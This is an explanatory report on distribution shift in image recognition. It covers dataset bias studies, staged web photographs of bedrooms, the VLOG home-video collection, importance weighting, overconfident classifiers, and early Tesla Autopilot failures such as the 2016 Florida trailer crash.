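# Distribution shift in image recognition: unusual road signs, obscured objects and staged web photographs

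## How image recognition learns from examples, and what distribution shift means

Image recognition is the use of computers to name what a picture shows, such as a breed of dog or a pedestrian at a kerb. Modern systems learn to do this from large collections of labelled pictures. They do well on pictures like those, but they can fail, often with high confidence, on pictures that a person finds easy. One Tesla owner found that his car kept braking for a stop sign printed on a roadside billboard while using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system, according to Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*. In *From Lifestyle Vlogs to Everyday Interactions*, Fouhey, Kuo and colleagues (2017) ran a standard scene classifier on video from ordinary homes, and it often mistook lived-in kitchens for laboratories or an ice cream parlour.

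The usual explanation for such failures is distribution shift, a difference between the kinds of images in a system's training data and the kinds it is used on. Inputs like those in the training data are called in-distribution, and inputs unlike them are called out-of-distribution.

### Training and testing on one source

To train a classifier, engineers collect pairs (x, y), where x is an image, stored as an array of numbers for the pixels, and y is a label from a fixed list. The classifier itself is a neural network, a function with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. For each image it computes one score per label, and a formula called softmax turns the scores f_1 to f_K into probabilities:

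probability of label k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K))

Suppose the list is kitchen, laboratory and bedroom, and a picture's scores are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The loss measures how bad this answer is. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label. Here it is 0.41 if the picture shows a kitchen and 2.41 if it shows a bedroom. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss over the training images.

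Engineers hold back part of the collection. They tune the system on a validation set and keep a test set for the end, to estimate how well the system will do on pictures it has not seen. As Kimura and Hino (2024) explain in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, the average loss on a sample is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss when the sample comes from the distribution in question. A test set drawn from the same collection as the training set meets this condition for that collection, but it may not meet it for pictures taken on a street or in a house.

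In classification, the system gives one label to the whole image. Researchers score it by top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is the first guess, or by top-5 accuracy, the share whose correct label is among the first five. Scene recognition is classification in which the labels are kinds of place; the network that misread the kitchens chose among 365 of them. In detection, the system has to find each object, draw a box around it and label the box. It can report objects that are absent or miss objects that are present, so researchers use two scores. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct. The detection rate, which technical papers call recall, is the share of real objects that it finds. If a detector reports ten pedestrians on a street with sixteen, and eight of the reports are correct, its precision is 80% and its detection rate is 50%. Occlusion, the partial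 or complete hiding of one object by another, is a common reason that detectors miss objects.

### What can shift

Write p_train(x, y) for the probability of meeting image x with label y in the training data, and p_use(x, y) for the probability of meeting the same pair once the system is at work. Distribution shift means that

p_train(x, y) ≠ p_use(x, y)

Dataset bias, a closely related concept, is a systematic difference between an image collection and the part of the world its makers want it to represent.

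The problem has no solution when stated this broadly. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the extreme case, in which the pictures stay the same but every cat now counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. Nobody could detect that change from the pictures alone. Any method therefore has to assume that some part of the distribution does not change.

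One such assumption is that the distribution of images, p(x), changes between training and use, while the probability of a label given the image, p(y | x), stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and Kimura and Hino credit the formulation to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. The textbook's example is a cat-and-dog classifier that is trained on photographs and then used on cartoons. The same kind of shift occurs when a classifier is trained on staged images, photographs whose scenes someone tidied, arranged or framed to look good or typical, and then used on images of an untidy room.

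Label shift is a change in how common each label is, p(y), while the appearance of each class, p(x | y), stays the same. People who build image datasets often aim for the same number of images in each category. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a thousand categories with a thousand images each. On a real street, some objects are more common than others, so a classifier trained on equal numbers will tend to predict the rare ones too often when an image is ambiguous.

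Both accounts assume a fixed list of labels. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) identifies a further change, the arrival of things that belong to no known class. A system might still label an unfamiliar cartoon cat correctly, because it is a cat. But if a road sign's design is missing from the label list, any specific label the system picks will be wrong. Real cases mix all of these changes. A car that moves to another country encounters new backgrounds, a different balance of vehicles and some signs that its makers never listed.

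### How an average hides a blind spot

Take a system that is right on 95% of common scenes and on 40% of rare ones. If rare scenes make up 1% of the test set, its average accuracy is

0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 40% = 94.45%

Now put the same system, unchanged, somewhere that rare scenes make up 20% of what it meets:

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 40% = 84%

The first test could hardly have revealed a weakness on rare scenes, because the system would have scored 94.05% if it had got every one wrong and 95.05% if it had got every one right. Roads and homes have a long tail of objects and situations that are each rare but together common. A test set may contain three images of any one kind, or none, in which case the system's performance on that kind does not affect the score.

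A model can also do well on test images from the same source as its training data by learning a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in that data but not in general. Dive into Deep Learning recounts an anecdote about an unnamed company that wanted a roadside detector for self-driving cars. Labelled photographs are expensive, so the company added images from a game engine to its training data. The detector did very well on test images from the engine but was useless in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned that texture.

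Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) go further in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, concluding that there is little statistical foundation for judging models on withheld test sets. They define a model's true accuracy as its average accuracy over every image it could encounter in use. Under standard sampling theory, a test score can estimate this figure if the test set is a random sample of those images, but dataset makers do not sample at random. They choose a list of classes and fill each one with images from search engines or their own cameras. A web-scraped dataset, which a program collects from websites or search engines, usually with the tags or captions found there, reflects what people choose to post and tag. Collecting ten times as many images in the same way reduces the random error but not the bias.

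A test on withheld pictures may show which of two models is better without accurately predicting how often either will be right. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (Chang and Lipson, 2019) describes an experiment in which Recht and colleagues built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by roughly 4 to 15 percentage points across some thirty models, but their ranking stayed much the same. The new pictures came from the same repository as the old ones, so the experiment is only weak evidence about rankings under a larger shift.

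### Reweighting, and where it stops working

When rare scenes are present in the training data but too few, there is a standard correction. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training image by

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

so that images which are more common in use than in training count for more. Under covariate shift the correction is exact on average, because p_train cancels:

Σ p_train(x) · [p_use(x) / p_train(x)] · loss(x) = Σ p_use(x) · loss(x)

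The left side is the weighted average loss over the training data, and the right side is the average loss in use. In the example above, a rare scene gets a weight of 0.20/0.01 = 20 and a common one gets 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. Applying those weights to the results of the first test changes the 94.45% to 84%, the correct accuracy for the new place. This requires no labelled pictures from the new place, because the ratio can be estimated from unlabelled ones. In the textbook's method, a second classifier learns to distinguish these pictures from the training images, and the weights are calculated from its output.

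In practice the method is fragile. When each rare image counts twenty times, a few odd ones can swing the result, and Kimura and Hino report that plain weighting is numerically unstable on small samples. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influence a deep network early in training, but that the effect fades if the network can separate the training data into its classes. Some common training techniques restore part of the effect, but there is no clear rule for how much of them to use.

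Weighting can't correct for images that occur in use but have zero probability in training. Calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero, and there would be no training images to apply it to. Suppose the training set in the example has no rare scenes. Common scenes then get a weight of 0.80, and the weighted error is 0.80 × 5% = 4%. The true error in use is 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 60% = 16%. The weighted error leaves out the 12 percentage points that come from rare scenes. Dive into Deep Learning mentions a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the frame, because its training set had no such pictures.

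Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove that whenever use includes cases that the training data lack, the weighted loss is lower than the true loss for every classifier. They illustrate this with red and blue points on a two-by-two grid, where the training data cover only the two left squares and the test data cover all four. In one arrangement of the colours, weighted training happens to draw a boundary that also works on the right. In another it fails completely, because the left squares hold no information about the right ones. Their solution requires someone to collect and label a small sample of pictures from the place of use. The method then picks out the examples that resemble nothing in the training set and adds them directly to the training.

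### Why confidence can stay high

It would help if a system at least signalled doubt about a strange picture, but softmax does not guarantee this. Its probabilities add up to 100% over the listed labels, whatever the picture, and the list may have no entry for "something else". The sensible output would be an even spread across the labels, but the loss is calculated only on training images and does nothing to produce an even spread on others.

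Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a version of this for ReLU networks, a very common type. The units in these networks let positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every score changes at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line. An input moved outwards in almost any direction eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the scores and the gaps between them grow roughly in proportion to the distance. Multiplying the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0 by five, for example, raises the softmax probability of "kitchen" from 67% to 99.3%, and the probability approaches 100% as the input moves further out.

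Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so no photograph can be arbitrarily far from the training data. Even so, a softmax probability does not measure distance from the training data. They also prove that radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to stored examples, give nearly equal probability to every label when the input is far from all of them. For ordinary pictures the evidence is experimental and includes the misread kitchens, where Fouhey and colleagues noted that the classifier was often confident when it was wrong.

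### From sensors to steering

Goldman and Tsotsos cite a target for road vehicles of at most one failure per hundred million driving hours. The best classifiers they mention are wrong on about one image in a hundred, even when allowed five guesses per image. A misread image does not necessarily cause a crash, however, because other stages of the car's software may catch the mistake.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, describes its cars as working in stages, starting with sensing. Cameras pick up colour and lettering, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed and keeps working in rain and fog. Recognition, which engineers usually call perception, uses these signals to identify objects such as cyclists, traffic lights and roadworks. Prediction estimates where each moving object might go next, and planning chooses the car's path, speed and lane.

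The car also uses a map. Before Waymo opens service in an area, it records lane markings, kerbs, crossings and stop signs in detail, and the car compares this map with its sensor readings to work out exactly where it is. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as one more input, which lets the on-board computer focus on what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. The software therefore gets information about a permanent stop sign from both the map and recognition. Until someone updates the map, it depends on recognition alone for a temporary sign, and a map made before the roadworks may contradict the cameras.

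Once the stages are separated, we can tell roughly where a failure began. Glare that blinds a camera causes a failure of sensing. The billboard case was a failure of recognition, because the software detected a stop sign but did not recognize that it was only a picture. If a car identifies a cyclist but misjudges the cyclist's next turn, the failure is in prediction. If it identifies a row of cones but drives through them, the failure is in planning.

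Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla, Waymo and the British company Wayve now all train their driving networks end to end. In this kind of training, an error in the final driving decision leads to corrections throughout the network. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component of its system quickly fuses the sensor signals, and another, a vision-language model trained on images together with text, handles rare scenes such as a vehicle on fire. A third component predicts, maps and plans, and a separate layer checks each path it proposes. The system still produces a readable list of objects, so engineers can check whether it detected a cyclist. In a pure end-to-end design, which turns pixels directly into steering commands, an investigator may have no such list and has to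 work back from what the car did.

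## 2011 to 2018: Dataset bias is measured, and web photographs of bedrooms prove to be staged

A withheld test set shows how well a system does on images from the collection it was trained on. Researchers can learn more by testing the system on a collection that someone else put together, but as late as 2011 almost no published work on object recognition did this. That year, Torralba and Efros's *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* tried it with the best-known collections of the time. They first trained a computer to play a game.

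### Telling image collections apart

In the game Name That Dataset, players look at a picture and guess which collection it comes from. Torralba and Efros took twelve collections, including the widely used ImageNet and PASCAL VOC, and trained a simple classifier on 1,000 random images from each. If all twelve had been fair samples of the same visual world, the classifier would have done no better than chance, or 8%. It was right 39% of the time on new images, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training data. Most members of their laboratories got more than 75% right when they saw three images from each collection, although these were the images that the classifier had found most distinctive. Torralba and Efros also ran the game at a 2011 conference, where one researcher, Lana Lazebnik, got every answer right. Other researchers repeated the classifier experiment in 2024 with far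 larger collections.

Part of the result is harmless, because some collections consisted of whole scenes, others of single objects, and one of household items on a black background. To remove these differences, Torralba and Efros trained a new classifier only on cars cropped from five collections. It identified the right collection 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They could see why from the most distinctive cars. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, PASCAL VOC had cars from unusual angles, and in LabelMe small objects often hid part of the car.

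Each new collection had been a reaction to the faults of earlier ones, but similar biases kept coming back in another form. Caltech-101's creators, for example, used Google to avoid professional stock photographs, and LabelMe's creators then wanted to avoid Caltech-101's single, centered objects.

### Testing on someone else's pictures

A classifier might identify a collection by some quirk of its photographs and still recognize cars well in every collection. Torralba and Efros therefore measured how much performance drops when a system is tested on a different collection from the one it was trained on. They trained a system on each of six collections with labelled cars and people, then tested each system on all six. The score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and summarizes precision across all detection rates. A system scores high if it ranks the real cars above everything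 else.

| Task | Average score on the system's own collection | Average score on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Finding images that contain a car | 53.4 | 27.5 |
| Drawing boxes around cars | 72.4 | 44.8 |
| Finding images that contain a person | 43.7 | 23.4 |
| Drawing boxes around people | 71.1 | 45.6 |

On average, the systems lost between a third and a half of their score. A loss that large would have dropped the winner of the PASCAL VOC competition to near the bottom of the ranking. The losses varied widely between collections. A car detector trained on Caltech-101 fell from a perfect 100 to 22.2, while one trained on PASCAL VOC only fell from 62.1 to 59.4.

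These losses don't measure bias alone, because some collections are easier than others. The ImageNet system for finding images of people scored 20.7 on ImageNet and averaged 33.9 elsewhere, largely because it scored high on Caltech-101 and another easy set. The experiment also couldn't compare any collection with the world itself. As Torralba and Efros point out, that would require a sample of the world, which would be another dataset with its own biases.

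They blame several kinds of bias for the losses. Selection bias arises when the makers of a collection favour certain kinds of image, such as street scenes or the results of keyword searches. Capture bias comes from photographers' habits, such as putting the object in the middle of the frame. In a Google image search for "mug" at the time, nearly all the mugs had the handle on the right. Label bias arises when annotators use different words for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn".

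Negative-set bias is less obvious. A car detector learns from pictures of cars and also from negatives, pictures without cars, which stand for the rest of the world. Torralba and Efros retested their detectors on the same cars mixed with negatives from all six collections. The score fell from 67.6 to 53.8 for the detector trained on SUN09, a set of scene photographs, and by 16% to 18% for those trained on LabelMe and PASCAL VOC. These detectors evidently mistook some of the new negatives for cars because they had not been trained to distinguish them. The ImageNet detector's score did not fall, which Torralba and Efros attribute to the variety of ImageNet's negatives. They also warn that, because nearly every photograph of a boat has water in it, a classifier can learn to recognize the water instead of the boat unless its negatives include plenty of rivers and lakes without boats.

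### What a borrowed image is worth

The usual answer to a weak detector is more training data, and the cheapest data are often in somebody else's collection. Torralba and Efros calculated an exchange rate. An image from collection A is worth α images from collection B if

score on B after training on n/α images from A = score on B after training on n images from B

For cars, a LabelMe image was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL VOC image on the PASCAL VOC test. Replacing 1,250 PASCAL images would therefore take about 4,800 LabelMe images (1,250/0.26). Scores rise only with the logarithm of the amount of data, so a gain of about 10 points would take an estimated ten times as many images, either 12,500 from PASCAL VOC or roughly 50,000 from LabelMe.

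An image from one collection was never as useful for training as an image from the collection used in the test. At best it was worth 0.91 of one, and on the Caltech-101 test, images from other collections were worth nothing. "Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" describes the value of existing collections for training a system that has to work in the real world as "better than nothing, but not by much". This is an extrapolation, because the study tested only on other collections, not in the real world.

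Torralba and Efros accept that the learning method is partly to blame, since a person grows up seeing a small number of places and still recognizes a car in a foreign city. But they argue that if a dataset shows only the rear of racing cars, no reasonable method will conclude that a family saloon seen from the side is also a car. Their detectors used hand-designed summaries of an image, such as the directions of its edges. Deep networks, which learn their own summaries from the data, came to dominate the field from 2012, and some researchers then thought that dataset bias was solved or nearly so.

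### Deep features recognize more, including the dataset

Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) checked this with twelve collections in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*. They fed each image to a network trained on ImageNet and recorded the activity of its last layers, known as deep features. They then trained simple classifiers on these features and, for comparison, on an older, hand-designed description of each image.

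Deep features made it easier to tell the collections apart, but they also improved recognition across collections, sometimes greatly. A car classifier trained on photographs from one Microsoft collection scored 9.7 on a laboratory set of toy cars with the older description, and 93.8 with deep features. But the Microsoft cow classifier, also using deep features, scored 97.7 on its own collection and averaged only about 21 on three others.

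A further test showed how much of that gap came from the negatives, the pictures without cows. Tommasi and colleagues kept the cows from the other collections but took all the negatives from the Microsoft set, so the classifier only had to separate the cows from a background it knew. Its average rose from about 21 to about 57. They conclude that better features can't remove this part of the problem, because it comes from the choice of pictures and not from how a computer describes them.

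They also argue that deep features sometimes make the bias worse, though that depends on how bias is measured. In a test with 40 kinds of object, switching to deep features raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on the Caltech-256 collection from 25% to 73% on that collection, and from 9% to 20% on scene photographs from SUN. The classifier improved on SUN, but its Caltech-256 score became a much worse guide to its accuracy there.

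Tommasi and colleagues also tried several remedies. One method splits each classifier into a part that all the collections share and a correction for each collection, then uses only the shared part on new pictures. This usually helped with the older features, but with deep features it did worse than pooling all the images. A much simpler method, self-labelling, worked. They trained a classifier on web images from the Bing search engine and used it to label pictures from the collection where they wanted to use it. They then added the two most confidently labelled pictures of each class to the training set, and ran this cycle ten times. Early mistakes can cause later ones, but this seldom happened with deep features. Like the reweighting described earlier, self-labelling needs pictures from the setting where the classifier will be used.

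### The world of tagged things

Comparing collections with each other can't reveal a bias that all of them share, and by the 2010s most of them came from the web. Fouhey and colleagues, whose example of misread kitchens opened this report, addressed that shared bias in December 2017. They contrast the real world with the "world of tagged things", their name for the part of it that people photograph or film, post online and label with words.

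Online photographs and videos differ most from real life in their coverage of ordinary activities. People may post and tag a video of themselves diving into a pool, but hardly anyone posts one of themselves opening a microwave, so a search for "opening a microwave" finds very little. HICO, an image collection built by searching directly for people using appliances, has 22 pictures with a microwave and 59 with a refrigerator.

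Where a search does find plenty of pictures, they may not be typical. Fouhey and colleagues called the search results for "bedroom" "hopelessly staged". Almost all of them showed a made bed. On their project page, the researchers add that the camera was usually two to three metres away, and that methods trained on pictures taken *of* bedrooms tend to fail on pictures taken *in* bedrooms.

### From a bedroom to a training image

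It doesn't take much selection to produce such a result. Here is an invented example. Suppose that 30% of bedrooms are tidy at any given moment, and that a tidy one is ten times as likely as an untidy one to be photographed, posted and tagged. Out of 1,000 bedrooms, 300 are tidy and 700 are not. If one in ten of the tidy rooms ends up as a tagged picture, that makes 30 pictures. For the untidy rooms the figure is one in a hundred, which makes 7. The tagged pictures then show a tidy room in

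30 / (30 + 7) = 81%

of cases, although most bedrooms are untidy. In general, if a share p of rooms is tidy and selection favours them by a factor r, the share of tidy rooms in the collection is pr / (pr + 1 − p).

A tenfold preference for tidy rooms can build up from small preferences, because each stage of selection multiplies the odds left by the one before. If photographers, uploaders and search engines each favour tidy rooms by a factor of 2, and taggers by 1.25, the total is 2 × 2 × 2 × 1.25 = 10, even if the annotators have no preference.

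The real stages are easiest to follow in Places365, the collection behind the misread kitchens. Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues (2018) explain in *Places* that they took a list of scene names from an earlier collection called SUN, whose makers had gone through about 70,000 English words and kept those that could complete the phrase "I am in a place". Then they searched the web for pictures.

Someone who photographs a bedroom may make the bed first, and also chooses when to take the picture, where to stand and what to include in the frame. In *SUN Database*, Xiao, Ehinger and colleagues (2014) compared photographs of objects with their own photographs of scenes. The box around a labelled object fills 36% of the picture on average in an ImageNet competition set, but 9% in SUN. They also had seven people write down every half hour what kind of place they were in, for a total of 284 hours, and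 the mix of places was quite different from the mix in SUN.

A web dataset can include only pictures that people have put online. According to Xiao and colleagues, the number of pictures they could find of a scene depended on how common the scene is, how often people photograph and share it, and how often they label it with the right word. No one has measured how much more likely people are to post a tidy room than an untidy one.

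The SUN dataset has more photographs of living rooms than of aeroplane cabins. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because people spend less time in aeroplanes and don't necessarily label the photographs they take there "airplane cabin". Similarly, a photograph of a child on an unmade bed might be labelled with the child's name and so never appear in a search for bedrooms.

Zhou and colleagues searched Google Images, Bing Images and Flickr. Because a scene name alone brings back similar-looking pictures, they combined each one with 696 common adjectives, including "messy", "spare" and "desolate". This gave them about 60 million candidate images and made their collection, Places, more varied. When workers compared pairs of pictures and picked the most similar pair, they chose one from Places 17% of the time, against 33% for ImageNet and 50% for SUN. Places could still contain few unmade beds,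 because this test only measured its variety relative to the other two datasets.

Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then read a definition of each scene, looked at examples of right and wrong pictures, and answered yes or no for each downloaded picture. The default answer was no, because more than half the downloads were wrong. In a second round the default was yes, and the workers rejected 25% of the pictures accepted in the first. For scenes that still had too few pictures, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the accepted ones, ran it on 53 million leftover pictures, and sent the workers only those it labelled with over 80% confidence. That step probably favoured pictures resembling the ones already in the collection, though it wouldn't have affected bedrooms, which were plentiful. The training set that most researchers use has 1.8 million images in 365 categories.

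*Learning from Web Data* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence of what this last filter does. It compared curated collections with unfiltered web images carrying the same labels, and found the web images of indoor scenes more cluttered. A network trained on a curated indoor set correctly classified 79.6% of that set's test images but 60.4% of the raw web images. Clutter can't account for the whole difference, because many of the web labels were wrong. In a parallel test on food, about a third of the web images showed no recognizable food.

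Very few untidy bedrooms remained after this filtering. In the published version of their paper, Fouhey and colleagues checked 200 bedroom images from Places365 and found unmade beds in 7%. If half of all beds are unmade at a given moment, which is again an invented figure, the filters together must have favoured made beds by about thirteen to one. *From Lifestyle Vlogs to Everyday Actions*, a supplement with sample pictures, also notes that many of the camera angles resemble those in estate agents' photographs.

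In the example with tidy and untidy rooms, importance weighting would restore the balance by giving each untidy picture a weight of 0.70/0.19, or about 3.7. Calculating this weight requires first finding out what share of bedrooms are untidy when they aren't being photographed.

### Finding ordinary rooms without searching for them

Other researchers had dealt with the shortage by hiring people to act out daily life. This gives realistic movements but is hard to do on a large scale. Charades, the largest such collection of scenes at home, had 267 participants, and in a smaller collection all 36 videos of a microwave showed the same microwave.

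Fouhey and colleagues reasoned that everyday actions do appear online, in videos that people post and tag for other reasons. They chose lifestyle vlogs, a popular kind of YouTube video in which people film their day at home, with titles such as "Daily Cleaning Routine!" They collected the videos first and then looked in them for actions such as opening a refrigerator, rather than searching for videos of those actions.

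The researchers began with 823 queries, some in English and others translated into 13 European languages, and got 216,000 candidate videos. Only 23% were relevant. A query for routines, for example, also returned gymnastics routines. The whole set was too big to download, so they labelled 1,500 videos by hand and trained a classifier on the four small preview images YouTube provides for every video. The classifier cut the list to 20,000 videos. A program split these wherever the camera moved or the shot changed, which gave 572,000 clips from a still camera. A second classifier removed most of the clips in which someone just talks to the camera, leaving 139,000. Finally, paid workers removed adult content and any clip in which nobody touches anything.

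The resulting dataset, VLOG, has 114,000 clips from 10,700 uploaders, which add up to more than 14 days of video. It contains 296 clips of people using a microwave, more than any earlier collection, although no one had searched for microwaves. In a sample of 500 frames, many of the objects people touched appeared only once, including a courgette, a bathtub and a piano. Fouhey and colleagues estimate from this long tail of rare objects that people handle about 346 kinds of object in the full collection.

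Lifestyle vlogs are staged too. The people in them get up at seven and drink black coffee, and the camera pans across a well-kept house. Fouhey and colleagues admit that the story of such a video is aspirational, but argue that its parts are real, because a person who pours coffee for the camera still pours coffee. The search queries also shaped the collection. Many of the videos show morning routines, so beds are very common, and the query "tidying bedroom" may have brought in more untidy rooms than a random sample of homes would have. The queries were only in European languages, so the collection doesn't represent homes elsewhere, which other researchers later photographed in many countries. In the published paper, Fouhey and colleagues say that VLOG covers a part of the visual world that other collections had missed, but is not an unbiased view of it.

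One result suggests that VLOG's broader data collection helped. Fouhey and colleagues trained a hand detector on VLOG and compared it with one trained on EgoHands, a smaller hand dataset with a similar number of labelled images. On a third dataset that neither had been trained on, the VLOG detector had an average precision of 56.3 and the EgoHands detector 31.4. Changing datasets still put a detector at a disadvantage. On EgoHands, the VLOG detector scored 70.9, while the detector trained on EgoHands scored 90.4.

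### A scene classifier in lived-in rooms

Fouhey and colleagues used VLOG to test whether training on staged images does any harm. They took a public network trained on Places365 and ran it on VLOG frames that annotators had labelled as a bathroom, bedroom, dining room, kitchen or living room. The network's top-5 accuracy was 85% on Places365 but 43% on the VLOG frames. To reach 80% on those frames, it needed 28 guesses per frame instead of five.

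The researchers give two reasons to doubt that the new frames were simply harder. People had no trouble with the frames and agreed on the labels. A simple classifier, built on features from another, unchanged network, also got 70% of the rooms right with its first guess. The pictures therefore held enough information to identify the room.

The second argument is weaker than it looks, because the simple classifier presumably learned from VLOG's own labels, which cover only a handful of rooms, while the Places365 network had to choose among 365 kinds of place. Some of the network's wrong answers may also have been defensible, since the Places list has hotel rooms and dormitory rooms as well as bedrooms, and Zhou and colleagues note that several labels can fit one scene. Allowing five guesses partly accounts for this overlap, and calling a kitchen a laboratory is still a mistake. The control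 shows that the frames were readable, but the 42-point drop reflects both the unfamiliar pictures and the difficulty of choosing from a long list.

Accuracy also depended on how close the camera was to the nearest object. The network was right on 66.5% of frames when that object was 1.2 to 3.7 metres away, 48.2% at 0.45 to 1.2 metres, and 28.2% at closer range. A bedroom seen from across the room looks much as it does in Places365, but a close-up frame may contain little more than a dresser or a pan on a lit stove.

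The published version has slightly different figures: 45% for the network, 72% for the simple classifier, and 66.8%, 48.7% and 27.9% for the three distances. It also gives the mix of distances in both collections, which allows a rough estimate of how much the distance matters. In Places365, 34% of the pictures are from the farthest of these ranges and 18% from the closest. In VLOG the shares are 8% and 40%. If all the remaining pictures are from the middle range, the mix in VLOG gives

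0.08 × 66.8% + 0.52 × 48.7% + 0.40 × 27.9% = 42%

which is close to the reported 45%. With the mix in Places365, the same network would score

0.34 × 66.8% + 0.48 × 48.7% + 0.18 × 27.9% = 51%

The difference is 9 points out of a total fall of 40, so the camera's distance explains some of the failure but probably not most of it. Even from across the room, the network did far worse than it had on Places365. Unmade beds, clutter and people in the way may explain the rest, but Fouhey and colleagues didn't test them separately.

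A smaller drop of the same kind had already appeared in the work on Places. Zhou and colleagues put an earlier network online and let anyone upload a photograph and say whether the answer was right. In 9,925 replies between 2014 and 2016, its top-5 accuracy was about 72%, compared with 81% on its own test set. The 72% figure is rough because people chose whether to reply. Zhou and colleagues thought it was impressive, given that people uploaded all kinds of pictures, many of which didn't really show a place.

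### Refrigerators, giraffes and missing negatives

Fouhey and colleagues also ran an object detector on the videos. It had been trained to recognize 80 kinds of object on COCO, a large collection of photographs with every listed object labelled. They kept only detections with a confidence above 90%. On COCO, 96% of such refrigerator detections were correct. On VLOG, only 44% were correct, although the detector found about the same share of the refrigerators that were present. It typically mistook things with shelves for refrigerators, such as an empty bookcase that someone was cleaning. It also reported giraffes in people's homes where surfaces had a blotchy pattern.

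They suggest that the training set lacked the right negative examples. COCO's creators had looked for pictures of giraffes, not of the savannah in general, so their pictures included no leopards. If giraffes are the only blotchy things in the training data, a detector can learn to identify them by their blotches alone. This shortcut works until the detector sees a blotchy cushion. Similarly, few people post pictures of empty bookcases, so shelves may have been enough to identify a refrigerator.

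The results across animals fit this explanation. Zebras, whose stripes are also unique in COCO, produced similar false alarms. Bears did not, and COCO includes dogs, whose fur a detector must learn to tell from a bear's. The earlier experiments also support the explanation, since detectors did worse when Torralba and Efros added unfamiliar negatives and better when Tommasi and colleagues removed them. But Fouhey and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis. They did not test it directly by adding leopards and bookcases to the training set and checking whether the false alarms stopped.

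Other factors may have contributed to the fall in precision. Precision drops when an object becomes rarer, even if the detector works just as well as before. A precision of 96% means 24 correct reports for every false one, and 44% means about 0.8, so refrigerators would have to be about thirty times rarer in VLOG than in COCO for rarity to explain the whole fall. That seems unlikely for videos filmed at home. The procedure could matter more. The detector looked at three frames per second and kept the highest score from each clip. An average clip lasts about ten seconds, which gave around thirty chances for a false alarm, although with a still camera most of those frames are nearly identical.

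Testing on COCO would not have revealed the fault, whatever its cause, because the detector scored higher on giraffes than on any other category there, and refrigerators were its second-best appliance category.

Both networks date from the mid-2010s, and each learned its labels from a single curated collection. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a newer system, trained on hundreds of millions of web images, would recognize a bedroom. But most of those images passed through the same photographers, uploaders, taggers and search engines.

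## 2016 to 2021: Early road failures, from a white trailer to a stop sign on a billboard

Companies that build driving systems can record their own pictures on the road instead of relying on what people choose to photograph and post. But they still have to decide which objects to label, and a rare situation may never occur while they are recording. Four cases from 2016 to 2021 show how such gaps can affect a car. US investigators examined two of the cases, both fatal crashes. The other two are known from the press and from a car owner's video.

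### A trailer seen from the side

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was travelling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across its path. The car passed under the trailer without braking, and its driver died. In a statement reprinted in CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)* (2016), Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky". This suggests that sensing failed because the trailer hardly stood out in the camera's image.

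In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path. The car's records contain no sign that it detected anything there. The NTSB also reported that the sun was high and behind the car, that a witness reported no problem with glare, and that the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other.

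The training images were partly the reason. The camera used a Mobileye chip that identified vehicles based on a large dataset of images of their rear ends. The side of a trailer was not a "true" target in that dataset, according to *ODI Resume* (2017), the closing report of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Torralba and Efros had described nearly the same problem in 2011, using the example of a dataset that shows cars only from the rear.

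The radar had a similar limit because it was built to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. To avoid needless braking, the system braked automatically only when the camera and radar data matched. Since January 2016, Autopilot had been able to brake for an obstacle the camera could not identify, but only with a matching radar signal. Tesla explained in a second statement, included in Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system*, that the trailer's radar signal would have looked much like an overhead sign's.

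In NHTSA's track tests, a Model S and a Mercedes avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle crossing in front of it. The white paint's poor contrast may have made the trailer in Florida harder to detect, but the system could miss a crossing vehicle even without that problem. The failure was therefore mainly one of recognition, and the designers had accepted it. None of the dozen manufacturers that NHTSA surveyed had designed its 2016 braking systems for crossing traffic, and the agency found no defect in Tesla's.

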